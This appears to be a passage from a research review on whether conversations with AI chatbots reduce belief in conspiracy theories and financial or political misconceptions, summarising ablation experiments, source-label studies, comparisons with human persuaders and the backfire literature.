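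The dialogue did not increase trust in the official account of the attempt on Trump, perhaps because investigators had barely offered one. It increased trust in the official account of Kirk's death by 5 points compared with the chat about pets, but not significantly compared with the fact sheet. It had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low in every group. In 34 conversations, the AI wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The main analysis included these conversations, but excluding them did not substantively change the immediate effects.

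### Did the effect carry over to later events?

Two months after the first attempt to assassinate Trump, a second gunman hid on his property and was later charged with attempted assassination. The researchers surveyed 270 of the people who had believed a theory about the first attempt. Those who had debated the AI were less likely than the control group to say that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48), or that only a powerful few would ever know it (0.52). An odds ratio of 0.52 means that if half of the control group held the second view, about a third of those who had debated the AI did.

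The preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less encouraging. It took place after a mass shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan, and 872 participants returned. Those who had debated the AI about Kirk were no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about the church attack (the difference was half a point). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events, but this difference was barely significant. It fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

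A further analysis found that people whose belief about Kirk had fallen more during the experiment also tended to believe less in theories about the church attack. About 12% of the initial change appeared in beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in general conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Rabb and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the analysis does not compare randomly assigned groups, so something else could have affected both ratings.

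These follow-ups tested whether scepticism about one event carried over to others, not whether people still doubted their original theory. The best evidence that a debunked belief stays weaker is therefore still the two-month follow-up in the 2024 study.

### Most participants still believed

In the first study of established theories, 27.4% of people who debated the AI ended up rating their belief below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The dialogue moved about 25 in every 100 people from belief to doubt, while 73 in 100 still rated their theory at 50 or higher. "Reduced belief by 20%" refers to the fall in the average rating, not the share of believers who gave up the theory.

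Most of that fall could have come from a minority of people. If each person who ended up below the midpoint had dropped by 40 points, that group would account for 11 points of the roughly 17-point fall, and everyone else would have moved by about 8 points on average. Some people would have largely abandoned the theory, and the others would have become slightly less sure of it.

The midpoint is also a crude test of success. Justin Dollman, who analysed data from a public version of the chatbot, points out that a fall from 40 to 20 halves a belief just as a fall from 80 to 40 does. A person who ends at 45 has hardly rejected the theory. Someone who goes from near certainty to "probably true" might still be less inclined to share the theory, and participants' stated intentions moved in that direction.

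### The needs behind the belief

Many psychologists explain conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as the need to feel in control, secure or special. If that were the whole explanation, facts should do little to change these beliefs, because the person would still need them. Any doubt an AI created should fade over the following weeks, or another conspiracy theory might replace the old one.

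In the first study, belief did not rebound within two months, and belief in other theories went down. The AI mainly offered evidence and alternative explanations instead of reassurance, and it would be odd for that to change a belief that rested wholly on emotional needs. The result fits better with the warehouse fire experiments, in which people relied less on a false explanation once they had another to replace it.

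But psychological needs may still matter for some believers. Among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world, the dialogue lowered belief by only 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The researchers did not measure whether participants felt more in control or more secure afterwards, so these needs could have persisted even though the belief weakened. Two months may also be too short for someone to find a new theory. Costello and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a role for needs. They also did not test people active in conspiracy groups, who could lose friends by giving up the theory.

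### Paid volunteers and willing listeners

The participants in these experiments were mostly Americans who take online surveys for money, and they had passed checks on their attention and writing. They may be more willing than most people to read several hundred words of argument. When the researchers repeated the 2024 experiment with people from Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive, belief fell by 11 points. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on unusually careful readers, though these respondents had also signed up for surveys.

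Paid participants might also lower their ratings to please the researchers. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite earlier work that found this is not a serious problem in anonymous online experiments. Participants would also have had to remember for two months what the researchers wanted.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, studied unpaid visitors who tried the chatbot on a public website. Of those with usable data, 61% were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% were unchanged and 17% were more certain. There was no control group, so some of these changes would have happened anyway, in both directions. The visitors were also far from typical believers. About 68% leaned towards the Democrats, and more visitors had a doctorate than had only finished high school. Some did not believe the theory they had entered, including the 6% who rated it 0 both before and after.

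The website is more useful for learning who is willing to have the conversation. It had over 30,000 visitors in its first few months, but the vast majority never finished a dialogue. About a third of those who began the survey asked the researchers not to use their data, and Dollman suspects these are the people researchers would most like to study. Even in the Trump experiment, where participants were paid, 32 people quit the debunking dialogue, while three quit the chat about cats and dogs. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged, which guards against overstating the effect.

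Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. They suggest that search engines could answer conspiracy-related queries with tailored summaries, or that AI accounts could reply to people who share false theories on social media. The second idea looks risky because Twitter users in Mosleh's field experiment later shared slightly less accurate news after an automated account corrected them in public.

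A general assistant has the advantage that its users have already chosen to talk to it, though usually about something else. Every participant in these experiments had stated a belief and given reasons for it before the AI began to argue. By contrast, a user who asks for help with an article about the Moon landings may mention in passing that NASA faked them. No experiment described here tested whether such a user would stay for three rounds of discussion.

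## Which part of the conversation changes minds?

The evidence and reasoning in the AI's replies seem to matter most. When researchers told an AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell only about a third as far as usual. Most or all of the effect remained when the replies were shorter or less friendly, or when people read a single message instead of having a conversation. That is encouraging for ordinary assistants, because few people who mention in passing that the Moon landing was faked will want to debate it for three rounds.

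*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. The researchers repeated the dialogue from their 2024 study and changed one feature at a time, a method called ablation in machine learning. If belief falls just as far without a feature, the feature wasn't necessary.

### Changing one feature at a time

The 2024 result had several possible explanations. People might have responded to the evidence, deferred to an AI that the researchers had introduced as neutral, or warmed to a patient partner who took their views seriously. The measurement might also have exaggerated the effect. The sentence people rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone who learned that one photograph was fake could lower the rating and still believe the theory.

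In the first experiment, 1,290 people each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 in one of eight versions. The baseline group had 333 people, and the other groups had between 127 and 164 each. The last column of the table leaves out people who started at the midpoint of the scale.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 (95% interval) | Ended below the midpoint |
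|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 16.5% |
| Inform only | Told the AI to give accurate information about the evidence, not to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 17.5% |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still persuading | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 19.5% |
| Debate | Told participants that they and the AI would try to persuade each other | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 15.0% |
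| Aim disclosed | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 14.8% |
| Evidence left out | Kept participants' evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 19.0% |
| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants described their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | 20.3% |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 5.7% |

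Only the version without facts differed clearly from the baseline. The two measurement changes made no detectable difference, so the 2024 result probably wasn't an artefact of how the researchers asked about belief.

This experiment had no control group, so the falls in the table are simple before-and-after differences. In the second experiment, scores fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something else. Subtracting that leaves falls of 9.5 points for the baseline and 2.4 for the version without facts, which would make persuasion without facts about a quarter as effective as the baseline. This estimate is rough because the second experiment used a newer model.

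The researchers told the AI in the no-facts version to avoid counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, but to make clear that it believed the theory was false. Its replies averaged less than one specific, checkable claim about events or evidence per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In most of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the event, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks.

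An explicit refutation alone made many English and German readers doubt a false exam statement. It had much less effect here, where people began with an average rating of about 82 out of 100 and the AI did not address their reasons.

The instructions for the no-facts version also ruled out logic, and the AI used emotional appeals instead, which may have put some people off. The experiment therefore shows that people needed the combination of evidence and argument, but it doesn't show which part they needed.

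### What the unchanged results leave open

Each comparison in the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. If one of the changes had reduced the effect by 4 points, or over a third, the researchers would have missed it more than half the time. "No detectable difference" therefore doesn't rule out losses large enough to matter to anyone designing an assistant.

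The effect of disclosing the AI's aim is the least certain. Reactance theory suggests that people resist when they know someone is trying to change their minds. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5, so the warning might have made no difference or removed more than half of the effect. Most of the other estimates are more reassuring. On average, the six versions that kept the facts did 0.6 points better than the baseline, with an interval from 2.1 points worse to 3.3 better, though this average could hide one change that helped and another that hurt.

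The changes were also milder than their names suggest. In the debate version, the researchers altered only what participants read beforehand. The AI had the same instructions as in the baseline and was not told that it was in a debate. In the inform-only version, the AI did not have the goal of persuading, but it still had to correct people by explaining why each claim was true or false, what this meant for the theory as a whole, and what was wrong with the participant's own points.

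Because the researchers changed one feature at a time, they don't know what happens when several change together. An AI that is brief, cold and open about its aim might do much worse than the baseline even if people tolerate each trait alone. The researchers also collected the second rating right after the conversation and did not follow up, so some versions may have had longer-lasting effects than others that the study could not detect.

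### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment tested whether people need to reply to the AI to change their minds. The 903 participants had the full three-round dialogue, read a single message from the AI, or chatted with it about one of the unrelated topics from the 2024 study. This time the model was GPT-5.2.

| | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 | Ended below the midpoint | Quit after starting |
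|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 14.6 | 23.1% | 5.1% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 16.8% | 0.8% |
| Unrelated chat | 1.4 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

Compared with the unrelated chat, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The researchers calculated a 97% chance that the dialogue lowered belief more than the single message did, but only a 7% chance that its advantage exceeds 5 points. Counting everyone who quit as unchanged narrows the gap from about 2.9 points to 2.2.

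The dialogues may have changed people's minds more than the single messages because they contained more arguments, not because the AI answered their objections. The dialogues averaged about 44 factual claims, compared with 19 in the single messages. Testing a single message as long as a whole dialogue would have separated these explanations.

The single-message result is more relevant to a general assistant, because a user who wants help with an article will usually read one reply and move on. But the AI wrote that message after the participant had described the theory and the evidence for it in two answers. A user who mentions a theory in passing has given no reasons for believing it, so an assistant would have to guess them or ask.

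Tailoring may matter a good deal. In the experiments on breaking news, the fact sheet was the same for everyone and did barely better than a chat about pets. This is only a hint, because the theories and models were different and nobody has yet compared tailored and generic messages on the same theories.

### Evidence, rapport and stories

Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's opening message in each conversation of the first experiment for its use of 16 persuasion strategies. They used a statistical analysis to group the strategies into five families, then looked at which families were associated with larger falls in belief, holding the other families and the version constant.

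Each standard deviation increase in rebuttal (contrary evidence, alternative explanations and flaws in the theory's logic) was associated with a 4.9-point larger drop in belief. Citing sources and experts was associated with a 3.2-point larger drop. The estimates for the other three families of strategies were close to zero: −0.1 for building rapport, −1.1 for stories and metaphors, and −0.8 for appeals to empathy and talk of harm. These are correlations, and the AI may have chosen different strategies for people who were harder to persuade.

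The comparisons between randomly assigned groups give stronger evidence about rapport. The inform-only AI scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport than the baseline, and the concise AI scored 1.1 lower, yet both reduced belief at least as much as the baseline did. The AI without facts built as much rapport as the baseline but had little effect on belief. Within the limits of what the experiment could detect, people did not need rapport to change their minds.

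Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief fell mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their particular claims. The others often complained that the replies lacked depth or evidence, or that the AI was biased. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but the complaints are informative because unpersuaded people have less reason to flatter the AI's arguments.

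Across both experiments, the number of specific factual claims in a conversation was unrelated to how far belief fell. The concise AI made about a third fewer claims than the baseline and the inform-only AI made about a quarter more, but neither differed detectably from the baseline in how much belief fell. Belief fell further in conversations with a larger share of logical points, such as the difficulty of keeping thousands of people quiet about a faked Moon landing for fifty years, and less in those with a larger share of moral and political remarks.

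Studies of political persuasion put more weight on the number of checkable claims an AI makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared different instructions to an AI and found that asking it to supply new information worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did. Instructions that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that the number of such claims explains much of the AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders.

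The two sets of results may reflect different tasks. A person with a loose opinion about a policy may shift a little with every new consideration. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory has particular reasons for it, and once the AI has answered those, further facts may add little. Costello and colleagues similarly suggest that people may need the right counterevidence more than a large amount of it, but they did not vary the two separately.

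### Does the AI have to try to persuade?

The inform-only result suggests that an AI can change minds without trying to. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It studied ten common misconceptions about money, such as that real estate is always a safe investment and that trading without commission is free.

American participants rated their agreement with each statement from −100 to 100, then explained why they found their highest-rated one convincing. Most then discussed it with GPT-4o. In a first study with 239 people, agreement with the misconception fell about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral opinion, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. The change was still there ten days later among the 41% who returned.

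The second study randomly assigned people to four groups, with 721 left after exclusions:

- The persuading chatbot had instructions to argue for the opposite of the misconception, and finance professors had supplied its reasons.
- The neutral chatbot had instructions to discuss the belief and help the person reflect, without steering them in either direction.
- A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, with no AI involved.
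- The control group defined financial terms.

Agreement fell 49 points more with the persuading chatbot than in the control group, equivalent to about 25 points on a 100-point scale. The neutral chatbot and the writing task made no detectable difference on average. But 27.6% of people who talked to the neutral chatbot agreed with the misconception at least 5 points more strongly afterward, compared with 10.8% of the control group and about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons. The neutral chatbot had no instructions to correct anyone, so this isn't a backfire effect. Ross and colleagues suspect that discussing a belief with a partner who doesn't challenge it makes the belief seem reasonable.

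They conclude that correction requires an explicit intent to persuade. But the persuading chatbot also had expert arguments and knew which side to take, while the neutral chatbot had neither. Considering evidence and intent separately largely resolves the apparent conflict with *Just the Facts*.

| | AI had instructions to give evidence against the belief | AI had no such instructions |
|---|---|---|
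| **Told to persuade** | Conspiracy theories fell 10.9 points; financial misconceptions fell about 25 more than in the control group | Conspiracy theories fell 3.8 points |
| **Not told to persuade** | Conspiracy theories fell 11.6 points | Financial misconceptions did not detectably change |

Belief fell substantially in both cells on the left, with or without persuasive intent. Ross and colleagues did not test a chatbot that had the professors' reasons but only had to inform, so their study can't show that intent matters in its own right.

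A different experiment also suggests that intent isn't necessary. When Costello and colleagues instructed an AI to argue in favour of conspiracy theories, it made no attempt to do so in 60 conversations and often presented accurate information instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. These may have been the theories that were easiest to refute, so belief might not fall in the same way for others.

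The belief being corrected probably matters too. GPT-4 readily recognises that the Moon landings happened, so an instruction to describe the evidence leads it to the correct conclusion. GPT-4o was less reliable on financial questions. When Ross and colleagues asked it five times how far it agreed with each statement, it agreed on average with several of the misconceptions, and its answers sometimes switched from agreement to disagreement. Advice such as preferring shares that pay dividends is widespread and sounds sensible, so an AI told only to inform people about it might have endorsed it.

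If so, the persuasive instructions also told the model the answer. Newer models may be steadier on these questions than GPT-4o, but the problem would remain for any mistake that a model and its users both make. Nobody tells an ordinary assistant which of a user's beliefs are false. It also isn't instructed to stay neutral, so its replies probably fall between those of the two chatbots.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers excluded people who sent the persuading chatbot fewer than three relevant messages, which removed 41 of the 185 who remained after the other checks. They didn't apply this rule to the other groups. People who barely engaged may have barely changed their minds. If those 41 had changed their views no more than the control group, the 49-point difference would shrink to about 38, which is still large. The paper also describes only the persuading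 chatbot as having multi-turn conversations, so the neutral one may have had less chance to influence people.

### Arguments below the user's level

In a third study, Ross and colleagues varied how advanced the persuading chatbot's language was. Participants placed themselves in one of seven bands of financial knowledge, and the chatbot wrote at their level, far above it, or far below it. Agreement with the misconception fell by 54 points when the language matched their level, 67 when it was above, and about 26 when it was below. The difference between matched and more advanced language could be chance. People who read the simplest arguments also found the chatbot less competent, convincing and useful.

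Talking down to users may therefore weaken a correction, but the experiment can't show that condescension was the cause. The researchers told the low-level chatbot to avoid words such as "stocks", "investment" and "market". Without those words, it is hard to explain why a well-run company can be a bad stock to buy, so the chatbot may have been unable to make its argument, which would make it similar to the AI without facts.

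The groups also differed in makeup. Only people who rated themselves average or higher could receive language far below their level, because the gap had to be at least three bands. In the first study, people with above-average knowledge had been harder to persuade. The comparison is even more doubtful because the rule about relevant messages removed 55% of the matched group but only 16% of the group that read the simplest language.

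A correction can use plain words instead of technical language, as long as it still gives the argument. The baseline prompt in *Just the Facts* asked for simple words that an average person would understand, and it worked well. An astronomy student can follow an explanation of how observers count sunspots from one minimum to the next. If an assistant replaces that explanation with a remark about the Sun having moods, she has nothing to weigh against her textbook.

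### What this means for tone

An assistant that disputes a firmly held belief should spend most of its words on the reasons. Compliments and expressions of understanding did not detectably help in these experiments, and they give the user more to read. They did no detectable harm either, so an assistant has no reason to avoid them.

The experiments provide little evidence about rudeness because no version used a hostile or insulting AI. David Rand, one of the researchers, described the chatbot as very polite in an interview for Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). He thought the politeness wasn't the key, but guessed that an outright rude chatbot would be less effective, saying "I bet it would work less well". He also pointed to studies in which the tone of a correction made little difference.

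These results also don't overturn the finding that a gentle suggestion works better than an order when a chatbot objects to someone's plans. The situations differ because a person arguing about the Moon landings is defending a claim and can reasonably expect a counter-argument.

In *Just the Facts*, the AI's replies averaged about 400 words in the baseline and nearly 200 in the concise version. The financial chatbots were told to answer in a few sentences and also changed people's minds, though over at least three exchanges and with expert arguments to draw on. Neither study shows how short a correction can be and still work. In both, the conversation was only about the topic being corrected, and a reply that also has to help with an article has much less room for a correction.

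Rapport could affect whether people keep reading, which these experiments hardly measured. About 3% of participants dropped out of the first experiment, with no detectable difference between the friendlier and cooler versions, but participants were being paid to take a survey. Someone using an assistant for their own purposes can close the window after the first paragraph.

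## Do people accept correction from an AI more readily than from a person?

People don't seem to accept a correction more readily just because it comes from an AI. In some experiments, they changed their minds more when they thought the writer was a person. But in text conversations, AI has been more persuasive than the debaters and fundraisers researchers paid to compete with it, apparently because it can supply more facts in less time.

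These results come from different kinds of experiment. To test the label's effect, researchers show everyone an AI's replies but tell some people that a human is writing. To compare how persuasive an AI and a person are, they have each make their own case.

### Reasons to expect either result

A student may lose less face in front of a chatbot than in front of a classmate. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people felt less need to manage the impression they made on a computer. People may also show less reactance towards a source with few human qualities, and may assume that a machine is objective, which psychologists call the machine heuristic.

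People might also accept correction less readily from an AI than from a person. A user may have caught a chatbot making things up, suspect its developer of political bias, or doubt that it understands why the belief matters to her.

Both expectations have precedents in research on algorithms. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, cites Logg and others (2019) on algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. It also cites Dietvorst and others (2015) on algorithm aversion, the tendency to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's. Someone could show both, preferring the algorithm until she sees it make a mistake. Neither idea was originally about chatbots that argue with their users.

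### The same replies under different labels

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued against a false belief in two rounds of conversation. Of the 955 participants, 506 described a conspiracy theory and 449 described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral tone or tried to sound like a person.

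Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. The experiment had no control group, so regression to the mean may explain some of the fall, but it should have affected scores equally under both labels.

The researchers could have missed a small effect of the label. Their estimate of the gap between the two types of belief had a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The labels also split the participants roughly in half, so the margin for that comparison should be similar. The researchers would probably have detected an average difference of 6 points, but they might have missed one of 2 points.

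The "expert" label was also ambiguous, because it did not identify the expert as human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people who saw it wrote as if their partner was a person, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. In an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin said the finding "does not mean that source effects never matter".

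The COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues did find a source effect. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them for three rounds. Some thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to a person, whom the researchers described as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group instead chatted with the AI about the fire department.

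Belief fell 7.9 points more than in the control group under the AI label and 13.8 points more under the human label, a gap of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had predicted the reverse. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a slightly greater threat to their freedom and self-image. These ratings contradict the idea that people lose less face in front of a machine, at least for this topic. But participants gave the ratings after the debate, so those who had changed their minds may have rated their partner more kindly as a result.

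The gap may also be too large because the researchers removed 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, who doubted that their partner was human. The AI-label group had no equivalent filter. Including those 87 would narrow the gap to about 4 points if they had changed their minds only as much as the AI-label group did, and to under 2 points if they had not changed their minds at all.

The experiments also differ in the kind of human named in the label. People who distrust vaccines might be warier of an "expert" than of a student. Ballot and colleagues suggest instead that health is more personal than most conspiracy topics, and that public opinion of chatbots has worsened since the earlier data were collected.

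In a third experiment, reported in *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. Each thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the expert label reduced certainty significantly more, but the ChatGPT label did not. Natasha Goel, one of the researchers, concludes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025) that people still preferred a human expert.

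None of the three experiments found an advantage for the AI label, and two found some advantage for the human label. An assistant can't honestly use that advantage, because it would have to pretend to be a person. The experiments tested only the effect of what people believed about their partner. A real student or journalist would know less about the theory, type more slowly and perhaps lose patience, so the results can't show how well a human would do.

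### Trust in AI

People who trust AI more are more likely to change their minds when it corrects them. Costello and colleagues combined three of their experiments, with 2,594 participants. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust went with a further 2.1-point reduction in belief (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2). On that estimate, the conversation would lower belief about 8.5 points more in someone who agreed with the statement (6) than in someone who disagreed (2).

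Trust helped but wasn't necessary. Even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average moved 10.7 points further than similar people in the control group. Some people may distrust AI too much to ever open a chatbot, and the experiments can't show how they would respond.

The researchers measured trust but did not change it, so some other trait of trusting people might explain the link. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried to lower trust directly. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Before a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of this message also included a photograph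 of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from the party they opposed.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more during the conversation.

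The warning had only a small effect on general trust in AI chatbots (d = 0.10), so it may have worked mainly by making people wary of this particular conversation. It removed over a quarter of the effect of the AI's facts without targeting the facts themselves. A user who has heard for years that a chatbot favours the other side may resist more than someone who read one short message, or may already have stopped using it.

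### AI against real human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the largest comparison with real people, covering nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants in the UK rated a policy proposal and then discussed it with a human or a leading AI model. Nobody told them which they had, so what the persuaders wrote varied while the label stayed the same, the reverse of the label experiments.

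The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the debaters among them competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how much attitudes shifted compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift towards the policy (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
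|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they did not improve significantly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed. It then did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

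These were attitudes to policies, and an AI might do better or worse at correcting false beliefs. Its advantage in producing facts should carry over to conspiracy theories, because a person would need to know the evidence on whichever theory came up. Boissin and colleagues think a person who presented the same facts as calmly would be just as effective, but they doubt that many people could assemble those facts in time.

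The result may matter less for everyday corrections. When our student asks for search terms, an assistant might correct her on the length of the solar cycle in two sentences. A teacher could write those two sentences too, so the AI would have little advantage left. The human persuaders were also strangers to their partners, and the researchers caution that an AI may not be more persuasive than someone the audience already knows and trusts, as the student may know and trust her teacher.

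Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The debunking dialogues about conspiracy theories kept nearly all of their effect for two months, but that follow-up was shorter and the beliefs were of a different kind.

### What people prefer and what changes their minds

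People often say they prefer human writing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found this preference in news, public health messages and donation appeals. It also cites evidence that ratings of a political message's quality do not necessarily match its effect on attitudes, so the researchers measured that effect directly.

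In one study, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the message came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1.0 point less under the AI label than under the human one, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more, so any penalty for the AI label was small. Participants judged the message equally accurate in all three groups. The researchers had picked policies on which few people have firm views, and someone defending a belief might care more about who is disputing it.

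In other experiments, labels and warnings changed what people said about AI more than how much it influenced them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that British readers thought an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, but that the label had limited other effects. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning made people trust AI-generated information less in general, but a misleading AI-generated article still influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without one. General distrust of AI evidently did not help people recognize which claims to doubt.

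A human label can also make readers less critical. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how logical online comments were. Among the 415 participants who correctly recalled the label they had seen, comments with faulty reasoning averaged 3.35 under a human label, 2.48 under an AI label and 2.35 in the control group. The AI label made little difference, while the human label seems to have led people to overlook some of the faults. If the same thing happened in the COVID-19 experiment, part of the human label's advantage came from people being less critical, which would help a false correction as much as a true one.

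### Fact-checks and social media

Most of these conversations were private. On social media, an AI may instead correct people publicly, by attaching a verdict to a post or replying to its author.

Research on AI-labelled fact-checks somewhat supports the idea that people see machines as neutral. Ballot and colleagues cite studies in which strongly partisan Republicans thought fact-checks were less biased when they were attributed to an AI, and in which AI-labelled corrections about COVID-19 provoked less motivated reasoning (reasoning towards the conclusion a person wants). Both results conflict with what Ballot and colleagues found in their own debates. A short verdict on somebody else's claim may seem more neutral than three rounds of argument against one's own belief.

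*Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues) describes three experiments on labels in which an AI rated the credibility of news. Accurate labels made people better at telling true news from false and less inclined to share false news. The experiments included the influence of peers and experts, as on a real platform.

Differences in accuracy complicate comparisons between AI and human fact-checkers. Indiana Public Media's *Think you're immune to the influence of Artificial Intelligence* describes an Indiana University experiment that compared how fact-checks from humans and from ChatGPT affected people's judgments of 40 political headlines. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checks identified 90% of the false headlines, but they were unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. If the two sources had different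 effects in such an experiment, the cause could be the quality of their verdicts rather than a preference for human correction. Newer models presumably make fewer of these errors.

Users of some platforms also summon chatbots into public arguments, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes. The person who made the claim then receives a public correction that an opponent requested. She may resent the chatbot as the opponent's ally, even if she would have found it neutral in private. The Twitter field experiment in which corrected users went on to share slightly less accurate news doesn't settle this, because its automated accounts looked human. Repeating it with accounts labeled as AI, and with some users correcting themselves after asking a chatbot privately, would show whether the AI source or the audience matters more.

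## Do corrections backfire on political and identity-laden beliefs?

Corrections usually don't backfire on political beliefs. A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens a false belief, and researchers have mostly failed to find one, even on subjects that divide Americans by party. However, the effects of political corrections often fade, and people can accept a fact without changing the related opinion. If backfire were common, an assistant might do better to say nothing when a user repeats a false political claim.

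### Weapons in Iraq

The idea that corrections can backfire spread through an experiment about the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 undergraduates a mock news article in which President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students' articles also cited a CIA report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the invasion began. The students then rated their agreement with the claim that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

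In 2006, the researchers ran more experiments with 197 students. One article quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped raise government revenue, and the correction was that revenue had fallen for three years after the first cut. The table shows how many students agreed with each false claim.

| False claim | Conservatives, no correction | Conservatives, correction | Other students, no correction | Other students, correction |
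|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | 32% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| The tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 36% | 67% | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue in their heads against unwelcome information and can end up with more reasons for their view than they had before.

Their other results were less dramatic. When they repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but made no clear difference to liberals, the group most likely to believe it.

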